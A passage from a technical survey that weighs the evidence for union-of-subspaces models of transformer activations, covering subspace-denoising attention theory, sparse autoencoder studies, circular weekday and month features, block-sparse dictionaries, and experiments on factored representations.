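The gain comes from each token reinforcing itself. In the head for its own subspace, a token's score with itself is its signal energy, about 64 in the example. Its scores with other members of its group average zero and have a standard deviation of only about 8, because the model draws their coordinates independently around zero. Softmax therefore gives nearly all the weight to the token itself, and the threshold turns this weight into $\tau$. (Dividing the scores by 8, as a standard head of this width would, lowers the self-weight to about 0.7.)

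In every other head, the token's projection is noise. Its score with itself is only about 2.56, and more than a thousand other tokens compete for the weight. No weight reaches one half, so the threshold sets them all to zero. A token in group $k$ then becomes

$$z_i \;\leftarrow\; (1 + \eta\tau)\,U_k a_i + \sum_{j\neq k} U_j e_{i,j}$$

The step increases the token's signal and leaves its noise unchanged. In the example, the token therefore stays about 5.3 units from its subspace, but the angle between them shrinks. Normalising the token's length afterwards would also reduce the distance.

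Softmax weights sum to one, so at most one weight per token can exceed the threshold of one half, which rules out averaging over neighbours. Averaging would not help anyway, because tokens are independent under Definition 1. It could help if the members of a group shared a common component, such as a nonzero mean.

*Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026) analyses a case in which tokens do share a signal. Some tokens contain the same hidden direction plus noise, and the rest are pure noise. A single query vector is trained on these tokens, without labels, to maximise the expected squared length of the attention output. Truong proves that, under suitable conditions, the query converges to the hidden direction or its opposite. This result covers the learning step that Theorem 1 skips, but only for one direction. It doesn't show that several heads would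 find several subspaces.

Theorem 1 has no causal mask, so it doesn't cover models like GPT-2, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Other tokens matter in the theorem only as competitors in the softmax. With a causal mask, the first token has no competitors, so every head gives it a weight of 1, and its noise grows as fast as its signal. In the example, a token needs about ten earlier tokens before its self-weight in a noise head falls below one half.

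The proof also establishes the growth factor only for the first layer, not for arbitrary depth. It shows that noise heads return zero at the initial signal strength, then applies the same bound after the signal has grown. But the scores between one token's noise and other tokens' signals grow too, and softmax puts increasing weight on the largest. Eventually one weight exceeds the threshold, and the head adds another token's signal to this token's noise. At the highest noise level the proof allows, the bound holds only until the signal has grown by one third, which is less than its growth in a single step of the example above.

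The update also explains how SNR can improve while compression gets worse. Lengthening the signal without changing the noise increases the coding rate in every subspace, which agrees with the result of Hu and colleagues.

### Simulations and trained networks

Wang and colleagues simulated the operator on tokens drawn from Definition 1, at noise levels of 0.2 and 0.5, and report that the SNR rose through the layers as the theorem predicts. These simulations check the algebra, but they assume the mixture, so they can't show that token representations in language models follow it.

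They also trained attention-only transformers (AoT), which have no MLP layers, on real text and images. One version uses MSSA and the other uses ordinary multi-head attention (MHSA). They trained the language models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tested them on other datasets without further training. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in the Children's Book Test (CBT), it chooses a missing name from ten options.

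| Model | Parameters | Layers | WikiText loss | Penn Treebank loss | LAMBADA accuracy | CBT names accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoT with MSSA, base | 102M | 24 | 4.65 | 6.03 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| AoT with MSSA, medium | 182M | 36 | 4.22 | 5.08 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| AoT with MHSA, base | 122M | 24 | 4.19 | 5.52 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, base | 124M | 12 | 4.13 | 5.75 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that subspace denoising is the core mechanism of transformers and that MLP layers bring "only marginal performance gains". The comparison between GPT-2 and the MHSA version partly supports the claim about MLPs. Removing them and doubling the number of layers lowered the LAMBADA score by two percentage points and improved the Penn Treebank result. But the MHSA version doesn't have to use the subspace operator (MSSA). The base model with MSSA scored 13 points lower than the MHSA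 version on LAMBADA, with 16% fewer parameters, and the much larger medium model was still 9 points behind.

On ImageNet, the MSSA version reached 71.7% accuracy with 22 million parameters, compared with 79.5% for a CRATE model with 39 million. The MHSA version reached 69.5% with 15 million, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer with 22 million. Small attention-only models also learned linear functions from examples in the prompt nearly as well as a GPT-2-style transformer.

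Unlike the network in the theorem, these networks use plain softmax without a threshold, so the noise heads no longer return zero. In the example with $\eta = 0.5$, one such step would increase the signal by 50% and the noise by roughly 15%. The SNR would still improve at first, but as the signal grew, the noise heads would increasingly copy other tokens' signals.

The networks also learn their bases during training, with a different set in each layer, and appear to use a separate output matrix. The 102-million-parameter model has 24 layers of width 1,024 and an embedding table of about 51 million parameters. This leaves enough parameters for two square matrices per layer, whereas MSSA needs only one. Hu and colleagues describe the same substitution in CRATE, where a freely learned output matrix improved performance but weakened the mathematical interpretation. Good test scores therefore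 show that a network with this general design can learn language, but not that its tokens form a mixture, much less that those of an ordinary pretrained model do.

### Attention heads in pretrained models

The coding-rate measurements come from CRATE networks trained on images, where the weights define the subspaces. An ordinary attention head has four different matrices, so it isn't obvious which subspace to use. Still, researchers can test some of the operator's assumptions on the weights of pretrained models.

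If the heads of GPT-2 matched the theory, their subspaces would be perpendicular. *Flag Varieties* (2026) takes vectors in one head's query subspace and measures the average share of their energy that lies in another head's. This share is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

| Model | Measured overlap | Overlap of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 0.083 | 0.083 |
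| GPT-2 small, pretrained | 0.188 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained | 0.100 | 0.031 |

Training thus made these heads overlap more than they would by chance in every layer of both pretrained models. At GPT-2's average overlap, 64 units of signal in one subspace would leak about 12 units into each of the others, far more than the 2.56 units of noise in the example. GPT-2's overlap also rises from 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last, whereas Yu and colleagues found that CRATE's learned subspaces overlapped less in deeper layers. The same average could come from a few nearly identical heads or from many that overlap slightly, so some of GPT-2's heads may still be close to perpendicular.

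Other measurements give more support to separate subspaces. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) reports angles of 70 to 85 degrees between query and key subspaces in trained transformers, or overlaps of about 0.01 to 0.12. It also extends one of its theorems from perpendicular heads to nearly perpendicular ones, so a theory of this kind may tolerate small overlaps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines what heads read and write, weighted by the data they process, and finds that they tend weakly to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones.

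The shared matrices fit GPT-style models poorly. MSSA makes the product of the query and key matrices exactly symmetric. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) finds that this product is less symmetric and more directional in decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, than in encoder-only models, such as BERT, which read text in both directions.

MSSA also writes to the subspace it takes its values from. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the subspaces of different heads in GPT-2 small. Of the 16 pairings of matrix types, value with output had the overlap closest to that of random subspaces. If all layers shared one fixed set of perpendicular subspaces, as in Theorem 1, each pair of heads would overlap either completely or not at all. This comparison doesn't test whether a head's own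 value and output subspaces match.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also found a few heads that behave somewhat like those in the proof. These "identity heads" attend almost entirely to the token they are updating. They do this for tokens in general, whereas each head in Theorem 1 responds only to its own group. Several identity heads are in the early layers of GPT-2 small, and one in the fifth layer has unusually strong links to heads before and after it. Other heads in the same model mainly attend to the previous token, or to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. These heads move information between tokens, which the heads in Theorem 1 never do.

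## Evidence from sparse decompositions of activations

The weights of attention heads show which subspaces a model can read from and write to, but not where its token representations lie. For evidence of where those representations lie, Wang and colleagues cite three works on trained language models. Templeton and colleagues decomposed activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) did the same for LLaMA-2 in *PaCE*. Engels and colleagues studied GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

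Any set of vectors, including random ones, can be written as sparse sums, so the decompositions in these works are little evidence by themselves that token representations lie near a union of subspaces. Testing that claim requires an experiment whose result would be different if the claim were false.

### Millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Besides the SAE with 34 million dictionary entries, Templeton and colleagues trained two smaller ones, with about 1 million and 4 million, all on the residual stream halfway through the model. All three used fewer than 300 entries on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead entries, which stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working entries.

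Whether 65% is high depends on how well a similar dictionary would do on noise. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but suppose it is 4,096. Take a random vector and 34 million random directions, and pick the 300 directions with the largest dot products. Each has a cosine of only about 0.07 with the vector. When they are added up, though, their shared component along the vector accumulates, while the rest largely cancels. The best multiple of this sum captures a share of

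$$\frac{300 \times 0.07^2}{1 + 300 \times 0.07^2} \approx 60\%$$

of the vector's squared length. At a width of 8,192, the share would be about 43%. Random vectors have no subspaces to find, and real activations are easier to reconstruct because they vary more in some directions than in others. An explained variance of 65% is therefore weak evidence that the activations lie near the flats in the dictionary.

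The stronger evidence is that individual directions behave in interpretable ways that random directions would not. One feature in the largest SAE responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Templeton and colleagues chose several features that were easy to interpret and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating examples for each. The strongest activations nearly always matched the feature's proposed description. They also found features that respond to the same concept in several languages, and they could change the model's behaviour by changing a feature's strength.

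These results support the claim that meaningful directions exist, but Templeton and colleagues started by assuming that activations are sparse sums of such directions. They present dictionary learning as the natural method if one already accepts the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, and they did not compare their decomposition with a mixture model.

### A dictionary of 40,000 concepts in LLaMA-2

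Luo and colleagues wanted to remove harmful content from a model's activations without damaging the rest. They took as concepts the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts, and had GPT-4 write roughly 30 sentences for each. At each layer, they compared the activations from each concept's sentences with those for other concepts and kept the main direction of difference. Their experiments used the top 10,000 concepts.

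Let $D$ be the matrix with one concept direction per column. To decompose an activation $z$, they look for the list of coefficients $c$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert z - Dc\rVert^2 + \alpha\Big(\tau\lVert c\rVert_1 + \tfrac{1-\tau}{2}\lVert c\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an elastic net penalty. Its penalty on $\lVert c\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute coefficients, enforces sparsity as in an SAE. Its penalty on the squared coefficients helps when several directions are nearly the same, because it favours spreading the weight over them. Luo and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95, so the sparsity penalty dominates. They then set the coefficients of undesirable concepts to zero and rebuild the activation.

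The rebuilt activation also includes the residual $z - Dc$, the part that the concepts didn't explain. Ordinary denoising would discard it, but Luo and colleagues add it back because they suggest it may contain useful information that the dictionary misses, such as grammar. This possibility fits poorly with a model in which everything outside the signal is random noise.

They also looked for groups among the concept directions. In a two-dimensional map, words for education, countries, cities, food and clothing, and positive emotions formed separate clusters. For a more formal analysis, they joined each concept's directions from 19 layers into one long vector, reduced these vectors to 1,712 dimensions and ran a subspace clustering algorithm set to produce 200 clusters. One cluster contained "murder", "evil", "bomb", "cruelty" and "tyranny". When they sorted the concepts by cluster, the similarity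 table showed clear blocks, with high similarity within clusters and low similarity between them.

*PaCE* is the only one of the three cited works to apply an algorithm designed for unions of subspaces, but it applied the algorithm to the dictionary, not to the activations. The resulting clusters don't show that each activation lies in a single subspace, because the decomposition lets an activation combine concepts from any number of the 200 clusters. *PaCE* also joins 19 layers, so the clusters don't describe the geometry of any single layer.

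A side experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that describing an activation takes many concepts. They replaced the elastic net with a greedy method that stops after a fixed number of concepts. The edited model's safety score was 63.1% with 50 concepts per activation and 70.8% with 200, compared with 72.0% for the elastic net. The score measures the model's answers, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the concepts describe an activation.

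Like the SAEs on Claude, *PaCE* assumes that activations are sparse sums and doesn't test whether they come from a mixture of subspaces. In discussing future work, Luo and colleagues mention activations that lie in a union of low-dimensional subspaces. They describe this as a property that some networks, such as CRATE, have by design.

### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues asked a narrower question, which is whether some features need more than one dimension. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in a small space to every input on which it is active. To rule out features that merely combine simpler ones, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

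- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example. They often occur together, but neither says much about the other.
- The distribution is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, one of them with fewer dimensions. A feature for the breed of a dog might work like this if each breed had its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. A Gaussian is always reducible because a rotation can make its coordinates independent. This search was therefore for structure that Definition 1 excludes.

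Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into one narrow band:

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

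The tests use an ε of 0.1. A feature is a good candidate for irreducibility if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low.

To find candidates, they started from SAE dictionaries. They reasoned that an SAE with a sparsity penalty would cover a two-dimensional feature with many similar directions, so a group of similar directions might belong to one feature. In layer 7 of GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 dictionary entries into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and examined the resulting clouds of points.

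Three clusters contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, arranged in order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity and set the radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone. When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Under a different combination, the months fell to 105th.

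In Mistral 7B, the search produced about 2,700 clusters. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them and found circles for days and months, but no other clear irreducible features. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

The intervention experiments tested whether models use the circles. The prompts were questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right.

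Engels and colleagues took the activations at the token for the starting day or month and fitted a plane in which the days or months form a circle. They then moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. In the early layers of both larger models, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with that other day or month. Moving the activation on the circle was usually more effective than copying the top five principal components.

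Moving the activation in the plane found by clustering the SAE's features also favoured the new weekday answer over the old one. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's average lead was 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores), compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts. When Engels and colleagues reused both in layer 6, the SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle gave the two answers about equal logits.

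This is the best evidence for subspaces in the three works, because the experiments could easily have failed. A one-dimensional feature would not have produced a circle, and intervening on the circle would not have changed the model's answers if the model did not use it. But the experiments tested only a few planes on narrow sets of prompts. Engels and colleagues assumed that the rest of the activation is a sparse sum of other features, and they call their evidence for this wider hypothesis preliminary. Their result is therefore relevant to the interpretation of activations as sparse sums of components from small subspaces.

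They tested the clustering method on simpler, artificial data. Each point lay on one of two circles in separate planes, and the method recovered both planes. Because each point lay on only one circle, as the mixture reading assumes, the test didn't show that clustering would also work when an activation combines several circles.

### Why one feature becomes many directions

An SAE represents the weekday plane with a cluster of directions, although two numbers are enough to locate a point on the plane. Researchers call this feature splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give two reasons for it in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*.

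One is geometric. Suppose a feature fills part of a sphere of radius $t$ in $m$ dimensions, and an SAE may use at most $k$ directions for it at a time, with $k$ below $m$. To keep every reconstruction error below a small $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

$$N \ge C\,(t/\varepsilon)^{(m-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle of radius 1 and one active direction at a time, an ordinary SAE needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the error within 0.1, and 315 to keep it within 0.01. If it can use two at once, three directions at 120 degrees to one another reproduce the circle exactly. (Two would do if scores could be negative.)

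An SAE with dozens of active entries could use two of them to represent a circle, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. For example, suppose a point lies at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular dictionary directions. Reconstructing it exactly from these directions takes a score of about 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a third direction pointing at it needs a score of only 1. If the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 per unit of score, its minimum is 0.131 with the two directions and 0.095 with the third. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, even though the original directions already span it.

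The proof covers SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the scores, and assumes that the encoder finds the best scores for each input. It doesn't show that TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, must split features. But in a test on artificial data, TopK SAEs did split features when the limit on active entries was tight. When the limit was halved from 64 to 32, the number of directions that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, the number stayed near eight.

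Bhalla, Fel and colleagues examined splitting in a larger language model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle of weekdays. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the whole manifold. In shattering, each direction covers its own piece, with the pieces barely overlapping. In dilution, many partly redundant directions cover overlapping pieces.

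They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added SAE features one at a time and measured how much of it the features could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. For the manifold of years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the final digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

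Bhalla and colleagues also tested ways to recover the groups afterwards. Using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, they found that statistics on which features fire together separated the groups, but the angles between feature directions did not. Two directions that span a plane can be perpendicular, so features that belong together need not have a small angle between them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the angle-based search by Engels and colleagues could have missed features. With firing statistics, Bhalla and colleagues also found a manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, without searching for that concept specifically.

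They model each activation as a sum of points from several manifolds and call this an "additive mixture of manifolds", a name that is easy to confuse with the mixture reading. The model is an assumption, and they don't claim that networks satisfy it.

Multi-dimensional features may not explain all feature splitting. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that features are strictly one-dimensional and predict that larger SAEs recover more of them, beginning with the most common. A broad feature that splits in a medium-sized SAE should then reappear in a larger one, alongside its narrower versions. Peng et al. trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn whole texts into vectors.

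About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries had matches in every larger SAE. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes, though some broad features disappeared and then returned. These results support the view that many concepts have stable single directions, at least in text-embedding models. They are compatible with a circular representation of weekdays, because a model can have both kinds of feature, and about 30% of the features in the 4,096-entry SAEs lacked a match in at least one larger SAE.

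### Blocks of directions

If splitting comes from treating each direction as a separate unit, an obvious remedy is to make each subspace a unit instead. Dalili and Mahdavi do this with subspace-aware sparse autoencoders (SASA), and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues do it with block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Both methods divide the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. In the simplest version, the encoder gives every block $g$ a short list of coordinates $z_g$, keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest lengths $\lVert z_g\rVert$ and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction is the sum of the selected blocks' contributions, which is the general formula for the three readings with $s = k$.

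This removes both causes of splitting. A block with at least as many dimensions as the feature can reproduce every point on it. The length of $z_g$ stays the same when the coordinates rotate, so a point halfway between two axes is penalised no more than a point on one of them. The coordinates can be negative, so a block covers a whole subspace instead of a wedge. Fel and colleagues derive the same rule from a probability model in which each block is usually off and is otherwise uniformly distributed within a ball. The most probable decomposition then minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active block, wherever in the block the point lies.

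Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best SASA uses one block, which spans the feature's subspace. Their version also has a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions within a block. The proof allows only one active block, so it doesn't cover activations that combine several features.

Blocks also greatly reduce the number of possible flats. The main SASA on GPT-2 has 4,096 blocks of six directions and uses 20 blocks per token, which allows about 7 × 10^53 combinations. An ordinary SAE of the same size, with 120 of 24,576 directions active, allows about 8 × 10^327. Recording which units are active would take 179 bits for the SASA and 1,089 for the SAE. But 7 × 10^53 is still far more than the twelve flats of a twelve-part mixture. SASA and block-sparse featurizers are both sparse sums, with $s$ fixed in advance above one, so their success can't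 show that a token uses only one subspace.

Blocks help on artificial data, where the true features are known. Fel and colleagues made each data point by summing points from a few known curves and surfaces. The block matched to each feature explained 93% to 97% of the variance in that feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for the matching direction of an ordinary SAE. A mixture of factor analyzers explained 38%, but these data were sums by construction, so the low score isn't evidence against modelling real activations as mixtures.

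*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found a smaller advantage for blocks on a harder set of 128 features, half lines and half curved. On average, blocks explained 77% of a feature's variance, ordinary SAEs explained 36%, and SAEs whose directions had been grouped afterwards explained up to 65%. When some features tended to occur together, the best result for the grouped SAEs fell to 59%, while blocks stayed at 77%.

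Blocks split features too, though less often. A split feature in these tests almost always occupied two nearly perpendicular blocks, each holding part of its variation. Features split even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and every feature split when eight blocks were allowed to be active for four true features. In other cases, up to three one-dimensional features shared a block. The number of active blocks is therefore an unreliable count of the features in a token, even when the data truly are sums of subspaces. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

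### Results on language models and vision models

The evidence on language models comes from SASA, which Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. On GPT-2, they compared it with three kinds of SAE that had the same number of directions and training data. Two of the measures concern absorption, which occurs when the main units for a concept stay weak or inactive and other units represent it instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a snake feature represents the initial S instead.

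| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at telling members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for automatic explanations of units | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA reconstructs activations slightly less well, and its blocks are harder to describe in a sentence, but it keeps related information together. The comparison of concept families somewhat favours SASA, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored a whole block of six directions against single SAE directions. The other two comparisons in which SASA did better are fairer. For first letters, they scored single coordinates in every model. For telling members of a family apart, such as Monday from Tuesday, they allowed each model at most six directions.

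In Mistral 7B, mean first-letter absorption was 66.1% with an existing SAE and 25.9% with SASA. One SASA block also represented the months as a complete ring. In prompts that called for a month, removing the month block's part of the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a comparable part chosen at random had no effect. The remaining probability suggests that the model also represented months elsewhere.

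A single block can respond to several concepts. In GPT-2, one six-dimensional block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, though it could just as naturally be described as a subspace for time. Narrowing the blocks from six directions to two raised mean absorption in concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE.

Fel and colleagues tested their method on vision models, mainly DINOv3, which produces vectors for small patches of an image. They compared methods by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This includes the bits needed to name the active units, give their coordinates, correct the remaining error and store the dictionary. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction error alone can't show which size is right. Blocks gave shorter description lengths than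 single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and the best block size was between two and four.

They also allowed each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many were in use. The average settled near three. Their measure, stable rank, divides the total variance by the variance in the strongest direction, so it can understate the number of dimensions when the variance is uneven. For example, in their results on InceptionV1, an older vision model, one block represented the orientation of curves at every angle, which earlier researchers had found spread across many neurons and SAE features. Three pairs of dimensions held 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. If the variance is equal within the first pair, the stable rank is only about 3.4, although these six dimensions hold 89% of the variance.

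Fel and colleagues suggest that the three dimensions in DINOv3 may reflect the spatial nature of vision. We can't assume the same number applies to language, since GPT-2 did better with blocks of six than with blocks of two. The tests on artificial data also don't guarantee clean blocks in trained networks. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that links images with text, they found that most features were split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect on a feature.

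## Evidence for several subspaces in use at once

Sparse decompositions do not establish how many subspaces a token uses. Controlled experiments can test this more directly, because a researcher who designs the process that generates the training data can calculate what information a network has to track and predict the geometry that would represent it.

### Five processes in parallel

Shai and colleagues generated their training data from five hidden processes. Three move at random among three hidden states and emit one of three symbols at each step. The other two emit one of four symbols, and the information needed to predict each of them also fits in three numbers. Each combination of five symbols, one from each process, is a single token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens plus a start marker. The network receives only the token's number, and nothing in the data indicates that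 a token stands for five symbols.

Predicting well requires an estimate of the state of every process. The network could store these estimates jointly, with one number for each combination of states, or 3^5 = 243 numbers, of which 242 can vary freely. It could also store the five estimates separately, in ten dimensions. Shai and colleagues prove that this factored representation loses no information as long as each new token updates the five estimates independently. The processes can still influence one another under this condition. When each process in a chain depended on the symbols of the earlier ones, the trained network still used about ten dimensions.

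Explaining 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 afterwards. A joint representation would have needed 135. The main network was 120 dimensions wide, so it could not have held a joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions also learned the factored one.

A single linear map recovered the estimates for all five processes from the same activation, so each vector carries information about all five. This is stronger evidence against a mixture than the dimension count, which would also be ten if each token lay in only one of five planes.

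To find the subspace for one process, Shai and colleagues held the symbols of the other four fixed and varied only that one. They subtracted the average activation, repeated this for many fixed settings and ran PCA on the pooled results. They then compared the subspaces of different processes. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces, and $d_{\min}$ is the smaller of their dimensions, the overlap is

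$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{d_{\min}}\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B\rVert_F^2$$

The measure of overlap is the one used earlier for attention heads, and it is 0 for perpendicular subspaces. For all ten pairs of processes, training greatly reduced the overlap between the first two directions of one process and the first two of the other. Later directions still overlapped, but they accounted for little of the variance.

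In a second test, the five processes needed 14 dimensions in total when measured separately, and the combined data needed 12. The closeness of these numbers shows that the subspaces share few directions. Shai and colleagues also treat it as a sign that the subspaces are perpendicular, but subspaces can share no directions without being perpendicular. For example, two lines ten degrees apart span a plane, so their dimensions add up exactly, but their overlap is 0.97. The overlap measurements are therefore better evidence that the subspaces are perpendicular.

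The embedding table had the same structure. It used about 12 dimensions, the number needed to encode each process's symbols separately (two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four). Each token therefore had a component for every process before the first attention layer.

Shai and colleagues also tried data for which factoring is not ideal, replacing some tokens at random so that an observer could not tell which were genuine. The best estimates for the five processes then become correlated, and a factored representation loses these correlations. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% of tokens replaced, they stayed close to ten, but with heavier noise they added dimensions later. Recurrent networks showed a weaker preference for factoring.

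### One source out of two

In the five-process data, all five processes run at once. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, a 2026 article by Ray, Riechers and Shai, instead examines data in which each sequence comes from a single source, chosen from several at the start. Its simplest example is a hidden choice between two biased coins. If one coin lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%, and both are equally likely at first, then after six heads and two tails the odds in favour of the first coin are (0.7/0.3)^4, or about 30 to 1.

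If the sources have hidden states of their own, the best predictor has to track both the source and its state. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the probabilities of the two sources given the text so far, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ list the probabilities of the states within each source. The predicted geometry places the two lists side by side, scaled by these weights:

$$(w_A b_A,\; w_B b_B), \qquad w_A + w_B = 1$$

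If each source has three states, the possible values of $b_A$ form a triangle. As the context supports source A more strongly, the triangle for A grows to full size and the triangle for source B shrinks to a point. Over all contexts, the triangles for each source form a cone.

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from two such sources. Both sources used the same three symbols, so no single token revealed the source. On new contexts, a linear map from the activations explained about 98.5% of the variance in the predicted vectors, compared with 45% for an untrained network. When they kept only contexts where the source was nearly certain, the activations filled fewer dimensions.

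How closely this resembles a mixture depends on the context. Suppose $b_A$ and $b_B$ have equal length and lie in perpendicular subspaces. If the sources are equally likely, each subspace holds half of the vector's energy. If one source has a probability of 70%, the other source's subspace holds 16% of the energy, and at 90% it holds only 1.2%. Tokens therefore approach membership in a single subspace as evidence accumulates, but tokens early in a text lie between subspaces, which Definition 1 does not allow.

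Even the settled tokens do not match Definition 1, because the two full-size triangles have different centres. The predicted geometry has five dimensions: two for the states of source A, two for the states of source B, and one for the balance between the sources. A mixture of affine subspaces would fit this arrangement better than a mixture of subspaces through the origin.

The experiment doesn't show that networks must use this geometry. Ray and colleagues note that a network could store the same information by keeping both triangles at full size and storing the weights elsewhere, and then neither triangle would fade. They found the clearest results in networks with small initial weights.

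### What the training data should produce

The two sets of experiments together suggest that the geometry depends on how the parts of the data combine. If the parts vary at the same time, as the five processes do, each should have a subspace that every token uses. If they are mutually exclusive alternatives, their subspaces should fade until only one remains, provided the context identifies the right alternative.

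Ordinary text has both kinds of structure. Ray and colleagues give language, genre and speaker as examples of choices that are fixed at the start of a text and affect all later words. Suppose each of these three choices has ten options, and each option has its own subspace. Once the context is clear, a token's vector would be a sparse sum that uses three of the 30 subspaces, in one of 1,000 combinations. A mixture model of the whole vector would need a separate component for each combination that occurs.

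Ray and colleagues expect real models to have "sparse dense subspaces", in which few subspaces are active at a time and each active one uses all its dimensions. But their experiment tested only two sources, and Levinson (2026) calls it an open question whether models trained on natural text develop similar geometry. Levinson looked for it in Google's Gemma-2-9B by clustering SAE features into subspaces and searching these for triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Like *PaCE*, this procedure groups dictionary directions rather than tokens, so it doesn't test whether each token belongs to only one subspace.

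### Dividing GPT-2's representation space

Nobody knows a pretrained model's hidden processes in advance, so Huang and Hahn, in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for a division of the space using only the activations. They started from groups of mutually exclusive features. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a", but which one it is has little to do with the topic of the text. If each group has its own perpendicular subspace, each activation is the sum of one feature from each group.

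Suppose the floor of a room holds three possible arrows and the vertical axis holds two, and each data point is the sum of one floor arrow and one vertical arrow, with varying lengths. Projected onto the floor, the points fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Projected onto a wall, they spread over the whole plane and lie further apart. Huang and Hahn use this difference to find the right division. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, learns a rotation $R$ and splits the rotated vector into $S$ blocks of coordinates. For each token $n$ and block $s$, it finds the nearest other token, $n^*$, by the coordinates in that block alone, and adjusts $R$ to minimise

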